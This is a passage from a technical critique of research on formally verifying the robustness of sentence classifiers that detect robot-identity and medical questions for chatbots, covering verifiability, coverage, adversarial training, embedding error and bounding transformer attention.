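Because "refuted" and "unknown" both count as 0, verifiability depends on the tool as well as the network. On the text boxes of the 2026 competition, for example, verifiability was 38.7% with α,β-CROWN and 23.9% with CORA. Ladner and colleagues rank tools by points instead of by this percentage, awarding 10 for a proof and 10 for a valid counterexample. That makes sense for comparing tools, but a chatbot's designer needs the proofs.

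Generalisability, or coverage, is the percentage of test sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. If T is the set of those embeddings,

G = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |T|.

The formula for generalisability doesn't include the network or the verifier, so it counts sentences in unproved boxes too. Verifiability and generalisability can therefore both be high while the proofs cover very little. Suppose a verifier proves three of four boxes, and five of ten test sentences fall inside a box. Verifiability is 75% and generalisability is 50%. But if four of those five sentences are in the unproved box, only one of the ten sentences has a guarantee.

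### Robot questions and medical questions

The first dataset is R-U-A-Robot, described earlier. The second is from *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022), in which Abercrombie and Rieser collected medical queries written by people and had both crowd workers and experts label them. Individual crowd workers were sometimes unreliable at judging how serious a query was, but their combined labels agreed better with professional opinion on which queries were medical.

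Casadio and colleagues used 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries from this collection, which draws on Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs. They counted a query as medical only if a medical practitioner had labelled it that way. The original labels also grade the risk, but serious and critical queries were rare, so the researchers merged all medical queries into a single positive class. A chatbot could use the resulting classifier to recognise medical questions and avoid answering them.

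R-U-A-Robot contains many wordings of one question, while the medical queries concern many unrelated complaints. In both datasets, the negative class is everything else and has no common meaning to build a region around, so all the regions belong to the positive class.

With ordinary training, the classifier, which is the small network described earlier, averaged 93.57% test accuracy on R-U-A-Robot and 94.49% on the medical data over five runs. The researchers tried to prove its robustness with Marabou, a complete verifier, and ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation.

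To measure coverage, they altered the positive training sentences again. They report applying each typo rule and word rule four times per sentence, in random places, and they added Polyjuice's rewordings for the medical queries. This produced 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical queries.

### The trade-off

The table shows the results for the network with ordinary training. A dash means that the study gives no Marabou figure.

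| Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Alterations inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot: boxes from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| R-U-A-Robot: one shrunken box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
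| Medical: boxes from Polyjuice | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical: one shrunken box | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

With cubes, proving more regions meant covering much less language. ERAN proved almost all the small medical cubes, but together they contained only 10 of the 11,209 alterations. The larger cubes contained far more alterations, but ERAN could prove few or none of these cubes. Casadio and colleagues argued when they introduced ANTONIO that a proof over regions with no unseen sentences gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy.

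Grouping the sentences into 50 to 250 clusters did not produce a useful compromise. ERAN proved at most 1.33% of the boxes for R-U-A-Robot and at most 4.08% for the medical data.

On R-U-A-Robot, boxes built from alterations contained more alterations than the larger cubes and were easier to prove, although Marabou still failed to prove almost nine in ten of them. On the medical data, they were also easier to prove but contained few additional alterations. The Polyjuice boxes contained only 28 more than the larger cubes, even though some of the test sentences also came from Polyjuice.

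Multiplying verifiability by coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of alterations that the proofs cover. The estimate assumes that proved and unproved regions contain equal numbers of alterations and do not overlap. For the R-U-A-Robot word boxes, it is 5.6% with Marabou but only 0.9% with ERAN, which is lower than the 1.7% for the small cubes with ERAN. For the medical Polyjuice boxes, the estimates are 14% with ERAN and 18% with Marabou, compared with 0.1% for the small cubes. These figures may be too high, because small boxes are easier to prove and probably contain fewer sentences, though overlaps between boxes could make them too low.

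Because the word boxes and the larger cubes have similar average volumes, Casadio and colleagues conclude that a region's shape matters as well as its size. But an average is a poor control for size, because a few large boxes can dominate it. If one word box in a hundred had a volume of 1.28 × 10⁻²⁸ and the rest had almost none, the average would still be the reported 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰. Most boxes would then be much smaller than the cubes and easier to prove for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare each sentence's box with a cube of the same volume around the same sentence.

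### Training inside the regions

Developers can also change the network to make the regions easier to prove. Casadio and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which searches each region for a point the network handles badly and then trains the network to label that point correctly. Flinkow and colleagues write the standard version as two nested problems:

minimise over the network's weights: the average of max L(x′, y) over x′ in S,

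where L is the loss, y is the correct label and S is the region around a training example.

The search is projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier. Starting from the embedded sentence, it repeats the step

x ← proj_S [x + γ · sign(∇L(x, y))].

The sign of the gradient gives the direction to move in each coordinate, γ sets the size of the step, and proj_S returns the point to the box.

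The usual method uses the same step size in every coordinate, which suits a cube but not a box whose sides differ in length. If a box is 0.4 wide in one coordinate and 0.02 wide in another, a step of 0.05 would cross only an eighth of the wide side but overshoot the narrow one. Casadio and colleagues therefore give the step size, γ, a separate value for each coordinate.

Unlike the interval training that Jia and colleagues used for word substitutions, this method searches for bad points without putting an upper bound on the loss, so a verifier still has to check the trained network.

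For comparison, the researchers tried data augmentation, which adds altered sentences, labelled positive, to the training data. They used five typos, six word changes or five Polyjuice rewordings per sentence. The table shows the percentage of boxes that Marabou proved. "Other" means word changes for R-U-A-Robot and Polyjuice rewordings for the medical data.

| Training | Robot, typo boxes | Robot, word boxes | Medical, typo boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
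|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.88 | 11.69 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
| Typos added to data | 8.49 | 13.90 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
| Other alterations added to data | 3.87 | 11.30 | 39.00 | 38.22 |
| Attacks inside typo boxes | 30.41 | 41.93 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| Attacks inside other boxes | 25.82 | 45.12 | 81.94 | 82.24 |
| Attacks inside cubes, ε = 0.05 | 21.99 | 41.93 | 79.32 | 66.22 |

Adversarial training raised verifiability in every column. Verifiability was highest for boxes built only from repeated characters, at 45.87% on R-U-A-Robot and 83.48% on the medical data. Any loss of accuracy was small. Test accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points on R-U-A-Robot, and two of the three networks became slightly more accurate on the medical data.

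Accuracy was a poor predictor of verifiability. Of these R-U-A-Robot networks, the one trained with added word changes was the most accurate, at 94.59%, but Marabou proved the fewest typo boxes for it.

Even for networks trained with attacks inside the single box or the cluster boxes, ERAN proved none of the single boxes and at most 6.00% of any set of cluster boxes, perhaps because these regions are so large that they still contain variants of negative sentences.

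### Why adding examples did not work

Casadio and colleagues say that data augmentation decreases verifiability. With ERAN, augmentation lowered the percentage of boxes proved in every set built from alterations. On the medical typo boxes, for example, augmenting with typos reduced it from 39.71% to 7.59%. Marabou also proved fewer medical boxes after augmentation. On R-U-A-Robot, however, augmenting with typos raised the percentage Marabou proved in every set built from alterations, from 9.46% to 15.50% for the repeated-character boxes.

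ERAN and Marabou checked the same networks, so opposite changes in their results reflect a difference in proof method. For the R-U-A-Robot word boxes, adding typos reduced ERAN's figure from 1.80% to 0.24% but raised Marabou's from 11.69% to 13.90%. The network was apparently robust on at least as many boxes as before, but ERAN's approximate bounds had become too loose to prove it.

Augmentation probably helps so little because it requires the right label only at a handful of points. A proof must also cover the space between those points, where the network can mislabel inputs without raising its training loss. Jia and colleagues had a similar result with random word substitutions. An attack, by contrast, finds new points as the network changes, so it keeps testing whichever part of the region is weakest.

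### Whether knowledge of meaning explains the gain

Training inside cubes uses no information about rewordings or typos, but it achieved about 90% of the best improvement on the R-U-A-Robot word boxes and about 85% on the medical typo boxes, where it did slightly better than training inside the typo boxes themselves. These results support a weaker claim than Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that training works because the boxes reflect how sentences vary.

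With ERAN, the cube-trained network had the highest verifiability on every set of medical boxes, including 59.76% on the Polyjuice boxes, compared with 57.36% for the network trained inside those boxes. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that no single kind of region always gives the best result, and they attribute the general improvement to the regions' similar volumes.

Knowing the alterations made more difference on other boxes. With Marabou, verifiability on the R-U-A-Robot typo boxes was 8.4 percentage points higher after training inside the boxes than after training inside cubes. On the medical Polyjuice boxes, the difference was 16 points, although with ERAN the cube-trained network scored higher. The study gives standard deviations for accuracy but not for verifiability, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance. Most of the gain seems to come from attacking regions of a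 suitable size, and the right shape sometimes adds substantially to it.

Verifiability is also a flawed goal for training, because every region belongs to the positive class and a network that answered "positive" to everything would score 100%. The researchers' later experiment, which used boxes built from typos, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings, shows a shift towards answering "positive" more often. Adversarial training raised verifiability on R-U-A-Robot from 2.56% to 15.92%. Recall, the share of positive sentences that the network recognised, rose from 91.29% to 98.63%, but precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, fell from 95.68% to 84.97%.

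If the two classes are equally common, this means the share of negative sentences labelled positive rose from about 4% to 17%. With the larger GPT-based embedding, precision fell to 60.18%, compared with the 50% that always answering "positive" would give. Precision fell much less on the medical data, from 95.23% to 93.35% with Sentence-BERT. Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because an unnecessary disclosure does less harm than a missed one. That is reasonable for this chatbot, but a verifiability figure means little unless precision is reported with it.

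### What the 47.67% counts

The 47.67% coverage of the R-U-A-Robot word boxes includes sentences in boxes that no verifier proved. Casadio and colleagues write that they study generalisability only for verifiable regions, but their figures include unproved ones. The single box around all the positive sentences has a coverage of 50.91% and no proof. The coverage figures also stay the same after adversarial training, even though the number of proofs changes greatly.

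The test sentences come from the same original sentences as the boxes. For R-U-A-Robot, six of the eleven rules that produced the test sentences are the ones that produced the word boxes. Some of those rules allow only a few results for a given sentence. For example, a question with one verb has only one obvious negation, and a four-word question has only four single-word deletions. The test set therefore probably contains exact copies of sentences that the boxes were built to enclose.

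If negation, tense and number changes always gave the same result, 12 of the 44 alterations per sentence, or 27%, would be copies of this kind. This figure is only an illustration, because some rules may fail on some sentences. A separate coverage figure for typos would have been more informative, because typos were not used to build the word boxes.

Each original sentence lies at the centre of its own cube, so counting the originals would inflate coverage. The paper's definition includes them in the test set, but the researchers seem to have left them out, because the 989 small medical cubes contained only 10 of the counted sentences.

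### Sentences counted inside their own boxes

The later experiment has a more serious problem. Its coverage figures appear to count the same sentences that the boxes were drawn around.

The definitions suggest this, because the paper uses one symbol for both the altered sentences that form the boxes and those that test them. The totals also match. For R-U-A-Robot, the researchers list 14,450 typos, 12,223 Vicuna rewordings and 17,340 word changes available for building boxes, which add up to 44,013, the number of sentences in the coverage figure. The medical totals are both 15,530.

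The individual counts fit as well. The medical set has 4,945 typos and 5,934 word changes, exactly five and six for each of the 989 boxes. For R-U-A-Robot, the counts are five and six times 2,890, although the paper gives the number of boxes as 3,400. The paper's total volume for the earlier word boxes is also about 2,890 times their average volume. The researchers therefore probably used 2,890 boxes and kept the other 510 positive sentences (15%) for testing or validation.

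A box always contains the points used to draw it, so the coverage of all the boxes together would be 100% by construction. The reported figures are lower because this experiment counts only sentences inside proved boxes. If each box contained only its own alterations, and all had the same number, coverage would equal verifiability. The results come close to that:

| Dataset, embedding and training | Verifiability | Coverage |
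|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| R-U-A-Robot, Sentence-BERT, adversarial | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| R-U-A-Robot, smaller GPT model, adversarial | 11.27% | 12.80% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT, adversarial | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical, larger GPT model, adversarial | 24.92% | 25.48% |

The two percentages differ by at most 3.1 points in each of the experiment's 14 combinations. Although the GPT-based boxes have far greater volumes than the Sentence-BERT boxes, their coverage is low because verifiers proved few of them.

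Casadio and colleagues discarded alterations whose vectors pointed in too different a direction from the original's. This made the boxes smaller, yet coverage rose, which surprised them. They suggest that the boxes' greater precision outweighed their loss of volume. A simpler explanation is that verifiability also rose, and each newly proved box adds its own alterations to the count.

With Sentence-BERT, the researchers kept 86.5% of the robot alterations and 96.2% of the medical ones. The test set kept its original size, so it still included the discarded alterations, but these were no longer guaranteed to fall inside a box. If coverage merely follows verifiability, the ratio between them should fall by about the same factors, from 1.19 to 1.03 for R-U-A-Robot and from 0.99 to 0.95 for the medical data. The actual ratios after filtering were 0.99 and 0.96.

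Coverage gives a little information beyond verifiability. After adversarial training on R-U-A-Robot, coverage exceeded verifiability by 3.1 points, perhaps because some alterations fell into the proved boxes of other sentences. That would be real generalisation, and it is plausible for a dataset with many wordings of one question. But the gap would also appear if proved boxes had more alterations than average.

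### A test on independently written questions

Casadio and colleagues explain their method with diagrams that show sentences from a separate test set falling inside a region drawn around training sentences. A better experiment would measure how often this happens by embedding positive questions not used to build the boxes and counting how many fall inside a proved one.

A researcher could start with the 510 R-U-A-Robot questions that seem to have been set aside, but a grammar generated many of the dataset's positive examples, so some of these questions would differ only slightly from training sentences. The positive questions among the 370 utterances that Gros and colleagues later gathered from new crowd workers would be a harder test. For the medical classifier, the researcher would need new complaints as well as new wordings. Casadio and colleagues expect many medical queries to fall outside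 both their dataset and their proved boxes.

Unlike the current figures, such a test would estimate the share of real questions that the guarantee covers. It would also compare cubes and boxes fairly, because neither would be guaranteed in advance to contain any of the test sentences. The sample needn't be large. If none of 300 new questions fell inside a proved box, the designer could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 1%.

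There is some evidence that adversarial training itself helps with new sentences. Casadio and colleagues tested the networks on altered versions of the held-out questions. On R-U-A-Robot, the adversarially trained network recognised 94.66% of the altered positive questions, compared with 71.86% for the network with ordinary training, but its precision on the altered set was lower, at 81.25% compared with 94.77%. They do not report how many of the altered questions lay inside a proved box.

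## When a verified region contains sentences that do not belong there

A verified box can contain new sentences that belong to a different class from the one verified for the box. One of the boxes that Casadio and colleagues verified contains "You a chump", so the classifier is guaranteed to label this sentence as a question about being a robot. The mistake is in the specification, which required one label for everything in the box.

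Retraining the classifier to label "You a chump" correctly would make the property false, so the developer has to change the box instead.

Such errors have two main causes. First, an alteration may change a sentence's class, and the box then contains a wrong sentence because it encloses every alteration. Second, the embedding may place dissimilar sentences close together, so a box built only from correct sentences can still contain a wrong one.

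### How often alterations change the label

Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of sentences, each an original and an altered version. Rules produced 190 of the altered sentences by introducing typos or changing words, and the language model Vicuna produced the other 100. The annotators scored similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3. They also said whether the positive label was correct or incorrect for the altered sentence, or hard to decide. Each cell of the table gives the first annotator's percentage, then the second's.

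| Alterations | Meaning scored 3 or 4 | Perfect grammar | Label correct | Label incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, rules (110) | 86 / 84 | 57 / 8 | 88 / 85 | 1 / 5 |
| Robot questions, Vicuna (50) | 74 / 76 | 96 / 98 | 78 / 70 | 20 / 24 |
| Medical questions, rules (80) | 96 / 80 | 60 / 10 | 90 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
| Medical questions, Vicuna (50) | 74 / 70 | 100 / 94 | 88 / 74 | 4 / 0 |

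The rules often made sentences ungrammatical but seldom made their labels wrong. Vicuna wrote almost perfect English, yet the annotators rejected the label for 10 and 12 of its 50 robot questions. This is a problem for anyone building boxes, because a box needs thorough rewordings to cover the different ways people ask a question.

Medical labels more often stayed correct after rewording, probably because "medical" is a broad class. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", which is still about hair loss. But no patient is likely to type it, and including it may extend the box towards similarly odd sentences. Some rewordings of a question about headaches added a claim about low blood sugar. The added claim doesn't change the correct label if the classifier only separates medical from non-medical questions, but it could if the classifier also graded risk.

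A similar meaning doesn't guarantee the same label either. One original was a question about whether emotions in a computer would make "you a computer or an actual human", and the rewording changed the quoted words to "it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as close but agreed that the label no longer applied.

### Why disagreement about labels limits a proof

The annotators had similar totals but often doubted different sentences. The intraclass correlation measures agreement on individual items, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Casadio and colleagues report 0.29 for the label, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.39. Agreement was also poor for grammar, at 0.43, partly because only one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar. It was moderate for meaning, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69.

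The figure of 0.29 is only a rough guide because an intraclass correlation treats the annotators' codes (1 for "correct", 2 for "incorrect" and 3 for "unsure") as points on a scale. It therefore counts "correct" against "unsure" as a larger disagreement than "correct" against "incorrect", which makes little sense. A statistic designed for categories would have been more suitable. A simpler measure, available from the totals, is the number of pairs for which at least one annotator did not confirm the label, which is between 52 and 84 of the 290 (18% to 29%).

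This limits any certificate built on such alterations, because verification requires one label for the whole box. A verifier can prove that the classifier is consistent there, but if two careful readers disagree about whether a sentence in the box calls for disclosure, neither that proof nor a more precise verifier can show which of them is right.

Errors also accumulate because each box encloses several alterations. The robot boxes had about four Vicuna rewordings each. Suppose one rewording in five should have had a different label. Then 20% of the boxes would contain a wrong sentence if the bad rewordings always came from the same originals, and 59% would if they occurred independently. The sample of 50 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but the problem probably affects more than a handful of boxes.

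### How well embeddings separate near-opposites

Even with perfect alterations, a box's reliability depends on how well the embedding separates sentences with different meanings. Recent tests add to the evidence that a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated and used software to negate one sentence in each pair, turning, for example, "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner, using cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. When people had rated the partner as roughly similar, the negation was closer in 52% of cases, on average across the embeddings. Even when the partner was almost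 equivalent, the negation was closer in about 23%.

Negation may be one of the easier cases. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings on four kinds of edit to English sentences: negating them, swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general one. An embedding passed if it placed a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the edited version. None passed every time, and negation was the easiest edit in all three datasets. Some failures come from weak coverage of the other languages, so the scores don't carry over directly to an English chatbot.

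The order of difficulty still matters for the robot classifier. A negated question about being a robot usually keeps its label, but "Am I a robot?" asks about the user instead of the chatbot. If an embedding puts it close to "Are you a robot?", both can fall in the same verified region, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier mislabels "Am I a robot?"

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embeddings on physical quantities, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the Sentence-BERT model that Casadio and colleagues used. An embedding scored a point when, for instance, it placed "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". Guessing would score 50%, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 69.7%, and the best model scored 75.4%. For quantities in the same unit, two widely used embeddings placed 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5"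 look more alike. This is harmless when a classifier only has to decide whether a query is medical, but it would be a serious weakness if the classifier had to tell a safe dose from an overdose.

The vectors may still contain the relevant information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in a model that matches captions to images, adding "not" shifted a text vector by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction. A classifier that reads every coordinate can learn to use such a shift, even if the sentences with and without "not" have a high cosine similarity.

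A box contains every point between its lower and upper limits, including any wrong-class sentence that lies there, even if a classifier can tell that sentence apart from the others. An embedding can therefore support an accurate classifier even though boxes large enough to be useful contain sentences from the wrong class.

### Filtering alterations by cosine similarity

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad alterations before drawing the boxes. They calculated the cosine similarity between each alteration and its original,

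cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁ · v₂ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖),

and kept only alterations that scored above 0.6. The table shows the percentage that passed with Sentence-BERT.

| Original sentences | Typos | Word changes | Vicuna rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, positive | 87.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Robot, negative | 78.1 | 12.5 | 58.8 |
| Medical, positive | 96.1 | 99.6 | 92.1 |
| Medical, negative | 95.8 | 99.4 | 83.3 |

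The method is circular, because it uses the embedding to check for problems that the embedding may have caused. If E wrongly places an altered sentence near the original, that sentence gets a high score and passes. If E places a good rewording far away, the filter discards it, although it may be the kind of sentence the box should cover.

Negated sentences usually meet the similarity cutoff. In Cao's tests, the similarity between a sentence and its simple negation was between 0.6 and 1 for every general-purpose embedding. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working system that used the same cutoff of 0.6 to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, and the lowest score for any of the edits was 0.83.

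Frias's test sets are small, and the audited system used a different embedding from the one Casadio and colleagues used. The result also depends on how much of the wording changes. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. So the better embeddings do usually distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but whether a sentence passes a fixed cutoff also depends on how much it was reworded. The best cutoffs for lightly and heavily reworded text differed by a median of 0.26.

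The effect of a cutoff also depends on the embedding. With E5, a family of models that Cao tested, even pairs that people considered almost unrelated scored between 0.6 and 1, so a filter at 0.6 would remove almost nothing. Casadio and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, with 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of the positive robot questions passing under Sentence-BERT and 82% under the larger GPT-based embedding.

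The table's 12.5% pass rate for word changes to negative robot questions looks wrong, compared with about 99% in the other three groups. The two GPT-based embeddings gave almost the same low figure. Deleting or repeating a word shouldn't move negative questions so much farther than positive ones, so the cause is more likely a fault in the data, such as comparing alterations with the wrong originals.

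Casadio and colleagues also used ROUGE, a standard overlap score, to measure how many words the rewordings share with their originals. For medical questions, they report that the average share of the original's words found in the rewording rose from 23% to 55% after filtering. But the filter kept 92% of these rewordings, so if those averaged 55%, the full set must have averaged at least 51%. The two figures therefore can't be averages of the same kind, and they don't reliably show what the filter removed.

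Filtering improved the main results. With adversarial training and Sentence-BERT, the share of boxes that Marabou proved rose from 15.92% to 21.89% for the robot data and from 70.61% to 73.47% for the medical data. However, removing outlying points shrinks a box whatever the sentences mean, and smaller boxes are easier to prove. A direct test of the filter would apply it to the 290 pairs that people had already judged and count how many of the rejected alterations had lost their label. The study doesn't report this test.

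### Embedding error

To measure how often a region contains sentences of the wrong class, Casadio and colleagues define embedding error. Let S₁, …, Sₗ be regions meant for one class, and let V be a set of embedded sentences from other classes. Then

F = (1/l) Σᵢ I[V ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅],

where I is 1 if region Sᵢ contains at least one member of V and 0 if it contains none. A region with fifty wrong sentences counts the same as a region with one, so the researchers also report the percentage of V that falls inside any region.

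The sentences in V are negative sentences from each dataset, altered with typos, word changes and Vicuna rewordings. There are 40,270 for the robot classifier and 12,709 for the medical one. The table shows the Sentence-BERT results for robot questions.

| Training | Boxes proved | Boxes with a wrong-class sentence | Embedding error | Wrong-class sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.56% | 1 | 0.03% | 27 |
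| Adversarial | 15.92% | 1 | 0.03% | 72 |
| Adversarial, filtered alterations | 21.89% | 3 | 0.09% | 101 |

The highest figure for any embedding was 0.09%, and no medical box contained a wrong-class sentence. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but doesn't appear severe, and that a developer could in theory remove the few bad regions. Filtering was meant to exclude unsuitable sentences, but errors were more common with it, perhaps because the verifier proved more boxes.

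The percentages are misleadingly small because the researchers divide by all 3,400 boxes, while the count of bad boxes seems to include only those proved for the network in question. The first two rows use the same boxes, and a box contains the same sentences whichever network is checked. Yet one row has a single box with 27 wrong-class sentences and the other has a single box with 72. These must be different boxes, so the count must leave out boxes that weren't proved for that row's network. With ordinary training, 2.56% of the 3,400 boxes were proved, or about 87, so one bad box is a rate of 1.1%, not 0.03%. The corresponding rates for the other two rows are about 0.2% and 0.4%.

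Counting only proved boxes also hides most of the embedding's mistakes. If a box contains a negative sentence and the classifier labels that sentence correctly, the box can't be proved, so it isn't counted. Suppose that 10 of 100 boxes contain a negative sentence and that the classifier labels it correctly in nine of them. At most one of the ten can be proved, so the embedding error is at most 1%, even though 10% of the boxes contain a negative sentence. A low figure may therefore reflect an accurate classifier or a low rate of proof, and it is weak evidence about the embedding. Counting wrong-class sentences in every box, proved or not, would separate these effects.

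The result also depends on which sentences the researchers tested. Their V contains only alterations of sentences labelled negative. It leaves out rewordings of positive sentences that lost their meaning, such as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A bad alteration of a positive sentence is inside its box by construction, so it never counts as an error, although Casadio and colleagues say that embedding error captures both bad alterations and bad embeddings. The error rate can therefore be below 0.1% even though annotators rejected at least a fifth of Vicuna's robot questions.

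The negative alterations also have problems. The suspicious word changes make up 43% of the robot test set. Some labels in the original dataset are doubtful too. For example, "are robot you you a" is a negative training example because it is ungrammatical, although it closely resembles the scrambled positive questions that the boxes enclose. A fairer search would test near misses written for the purpose, such as "Am I a robot?" and "Are you a robot fan?".

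Finally, a region can have no embedding error because it contains hardly any new sentences. The smallest ε-cubes would probably do very well on this measure. After adversarial training, the proved robot boxes contained 0.18% of the wrong-class alterations. To interpret that figure, we would need to know what percentage of independently written positive questions fall inside the same boxes. If it were 20%, the boxes would be separating the classes well, but if it were also about 0.2%, a positive question would be no more likely to fall inside them than a wrong-class alteration. The study's coverage figure can't provide this comparison, because it appears to count the sentences that the boxes were built from.

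The medical result needs the same caution because its negative examples are non-medical queries, which may differ from the positive ones in topic and vocabulary. The robot dataset is the harder test because it includes negative questions chosen to resemble positive ones.

### Why the certified class matters

The harm from a misplaced sentence depends on which label the proof guarantees. A false positive lowers precision, and a false negative lowers recall. (A footnote in the paper by Casadio and colleagues swaps the formulas for precision and recall, though its discussion of the results follows the standard definitions.)

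Casadio and colleagues certify the positive class, which contains the queries a chatbot must handle with care. The network is guaranteed to classify every sentence inside a proved box as positive, so it can't miss a positive sentence there, but any negative sentence there is a false positive. The chatbot then discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked, or declines to answer a harmless question. The guarantee doesn't cover positive sentences outside the proved boxes.

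Certifying the negative class carries the opposite risk. Suppose a chatbot answers any question that its filter labels "not medical", and a developer proves that every point in a box around a question about wine and pasta gets that label. If the box also contains "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", the proof guarantees a false negative, in which the filter lets through a medical question it was meant to stop.

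Too many false alarms can still make a filter unusable, particularly if the dangerous class is rare. If one message in 1,000 asked whether the user was talking to a robot, and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be about ten needless disclosures for every real question. That may be tolerable if each false alarm only adds a sentence to the reply, but it would be harder to accept if each one ended the conversation.

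A developer who draws boxes for both classes can catch some errors before running a verifier. Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap in every coordinate, and checking this takes only 30 comparisons for this classifier. If a positive box overlaps a negative one, no network can satisfy both properties, because the points in both boxes would need two labels. At least one of the boxes has to be redrawn, and a person has to read the sentences behind them to decide which.

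## Certifying the language model itself

All the proofs about the robot and medical classifiers cover only N, which has 4,226 parameters, and not the encoder E, Sentence-BERT, which has about 22 million.

A proof about N doesn't limit how far E moves a sentence's vector when a user changes a letter. The designer can embed "Are yuo a robot?" and check whether its vector falls in a verified box, but this method can show that every allowed change to a question keeps the label only if the designer tries them all.

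A verifier can prove that in one step only if it treats E and N as a single network and starts from a region of word vectors. The proof then covers every word vector in the region, from input to label, so the designer no longer needs to ask which sentence vectors fall inside a box. However, such a region fixes the number of words, as with word substitutions, and the encoder contains operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU.

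### Why attention is hard to bound

Sentence-BERT and most current language models are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. For each word, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of weighted sums. The score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights, and the word's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, the layer computes

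softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

In a ReLU network, every nonlinear step acts on one changing number. In an attention layer, the verifier has to bound products in which both factors change with the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verification method for transformers, which encloses each product between two planes. Suppose a query coordinate q lies between l_q and u_q, and a key coordinate k between l_k and u_k. Neither q − l_q nor u_k − k can be negative, so their product can't be either, and expanding it gives

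qk ≤ u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k.

The same argument with q − l_q and k − l_k gives a lower bound. Both bounds are linear in q and k, so linear relaxation can continue through the layer.

The planes can be loose. Let an input coordinate x vary between −1 and 1, and let q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x. The product qk is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. But q and k each range from 0 to 2, so the upper plane is 2q = 2 + 2x, which reaches 4, the same bound that plain intervals give.

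Softmax needs further approximations. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials with lines, then the reciprocal of their sum, and then the product of the two. Multiplying the attention weights by the values requires bounding more products. In a model with 512 numbers per word, a ten-word sentence involves about 100,000 products in each attention layer, and any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next layer.

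Each word's output depends on every word's input, so tracing bounds back to the network's input takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. This reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor of the sentence length.

Bonaert and colleagues' 2021 method, DeepT, uses zonotopes adapted to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls. Its average certified radii were 28 times larger than the best earlier ones, and it could certify some sentences against attacks that replace every word with a synonym. According to Casadio and colleagues, the transformers in both studies had around a million parameters.

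Exact verification is possible if the designer changes the model. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, studied transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax also produces weights that sum to 1, but its graph consists of flat pieces, which an exact solver can handle. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the solver must also handle quadratic constraints, and the method does not scale as well as relaxation.

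### Tighter bounds for products

The example has a second upper bound, qk ≤ 2k, which follows because the product of u_q − q and k − l_k is nonnegative. It is as valid as the plane 2q, and it is exact at q = 2 and k = 0, where 2q is loosest. Taking the smaller of the two bounds is better than using either alone, but the result isn't linear, and carrying both planes through every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

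Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this by writing the smaller bound with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

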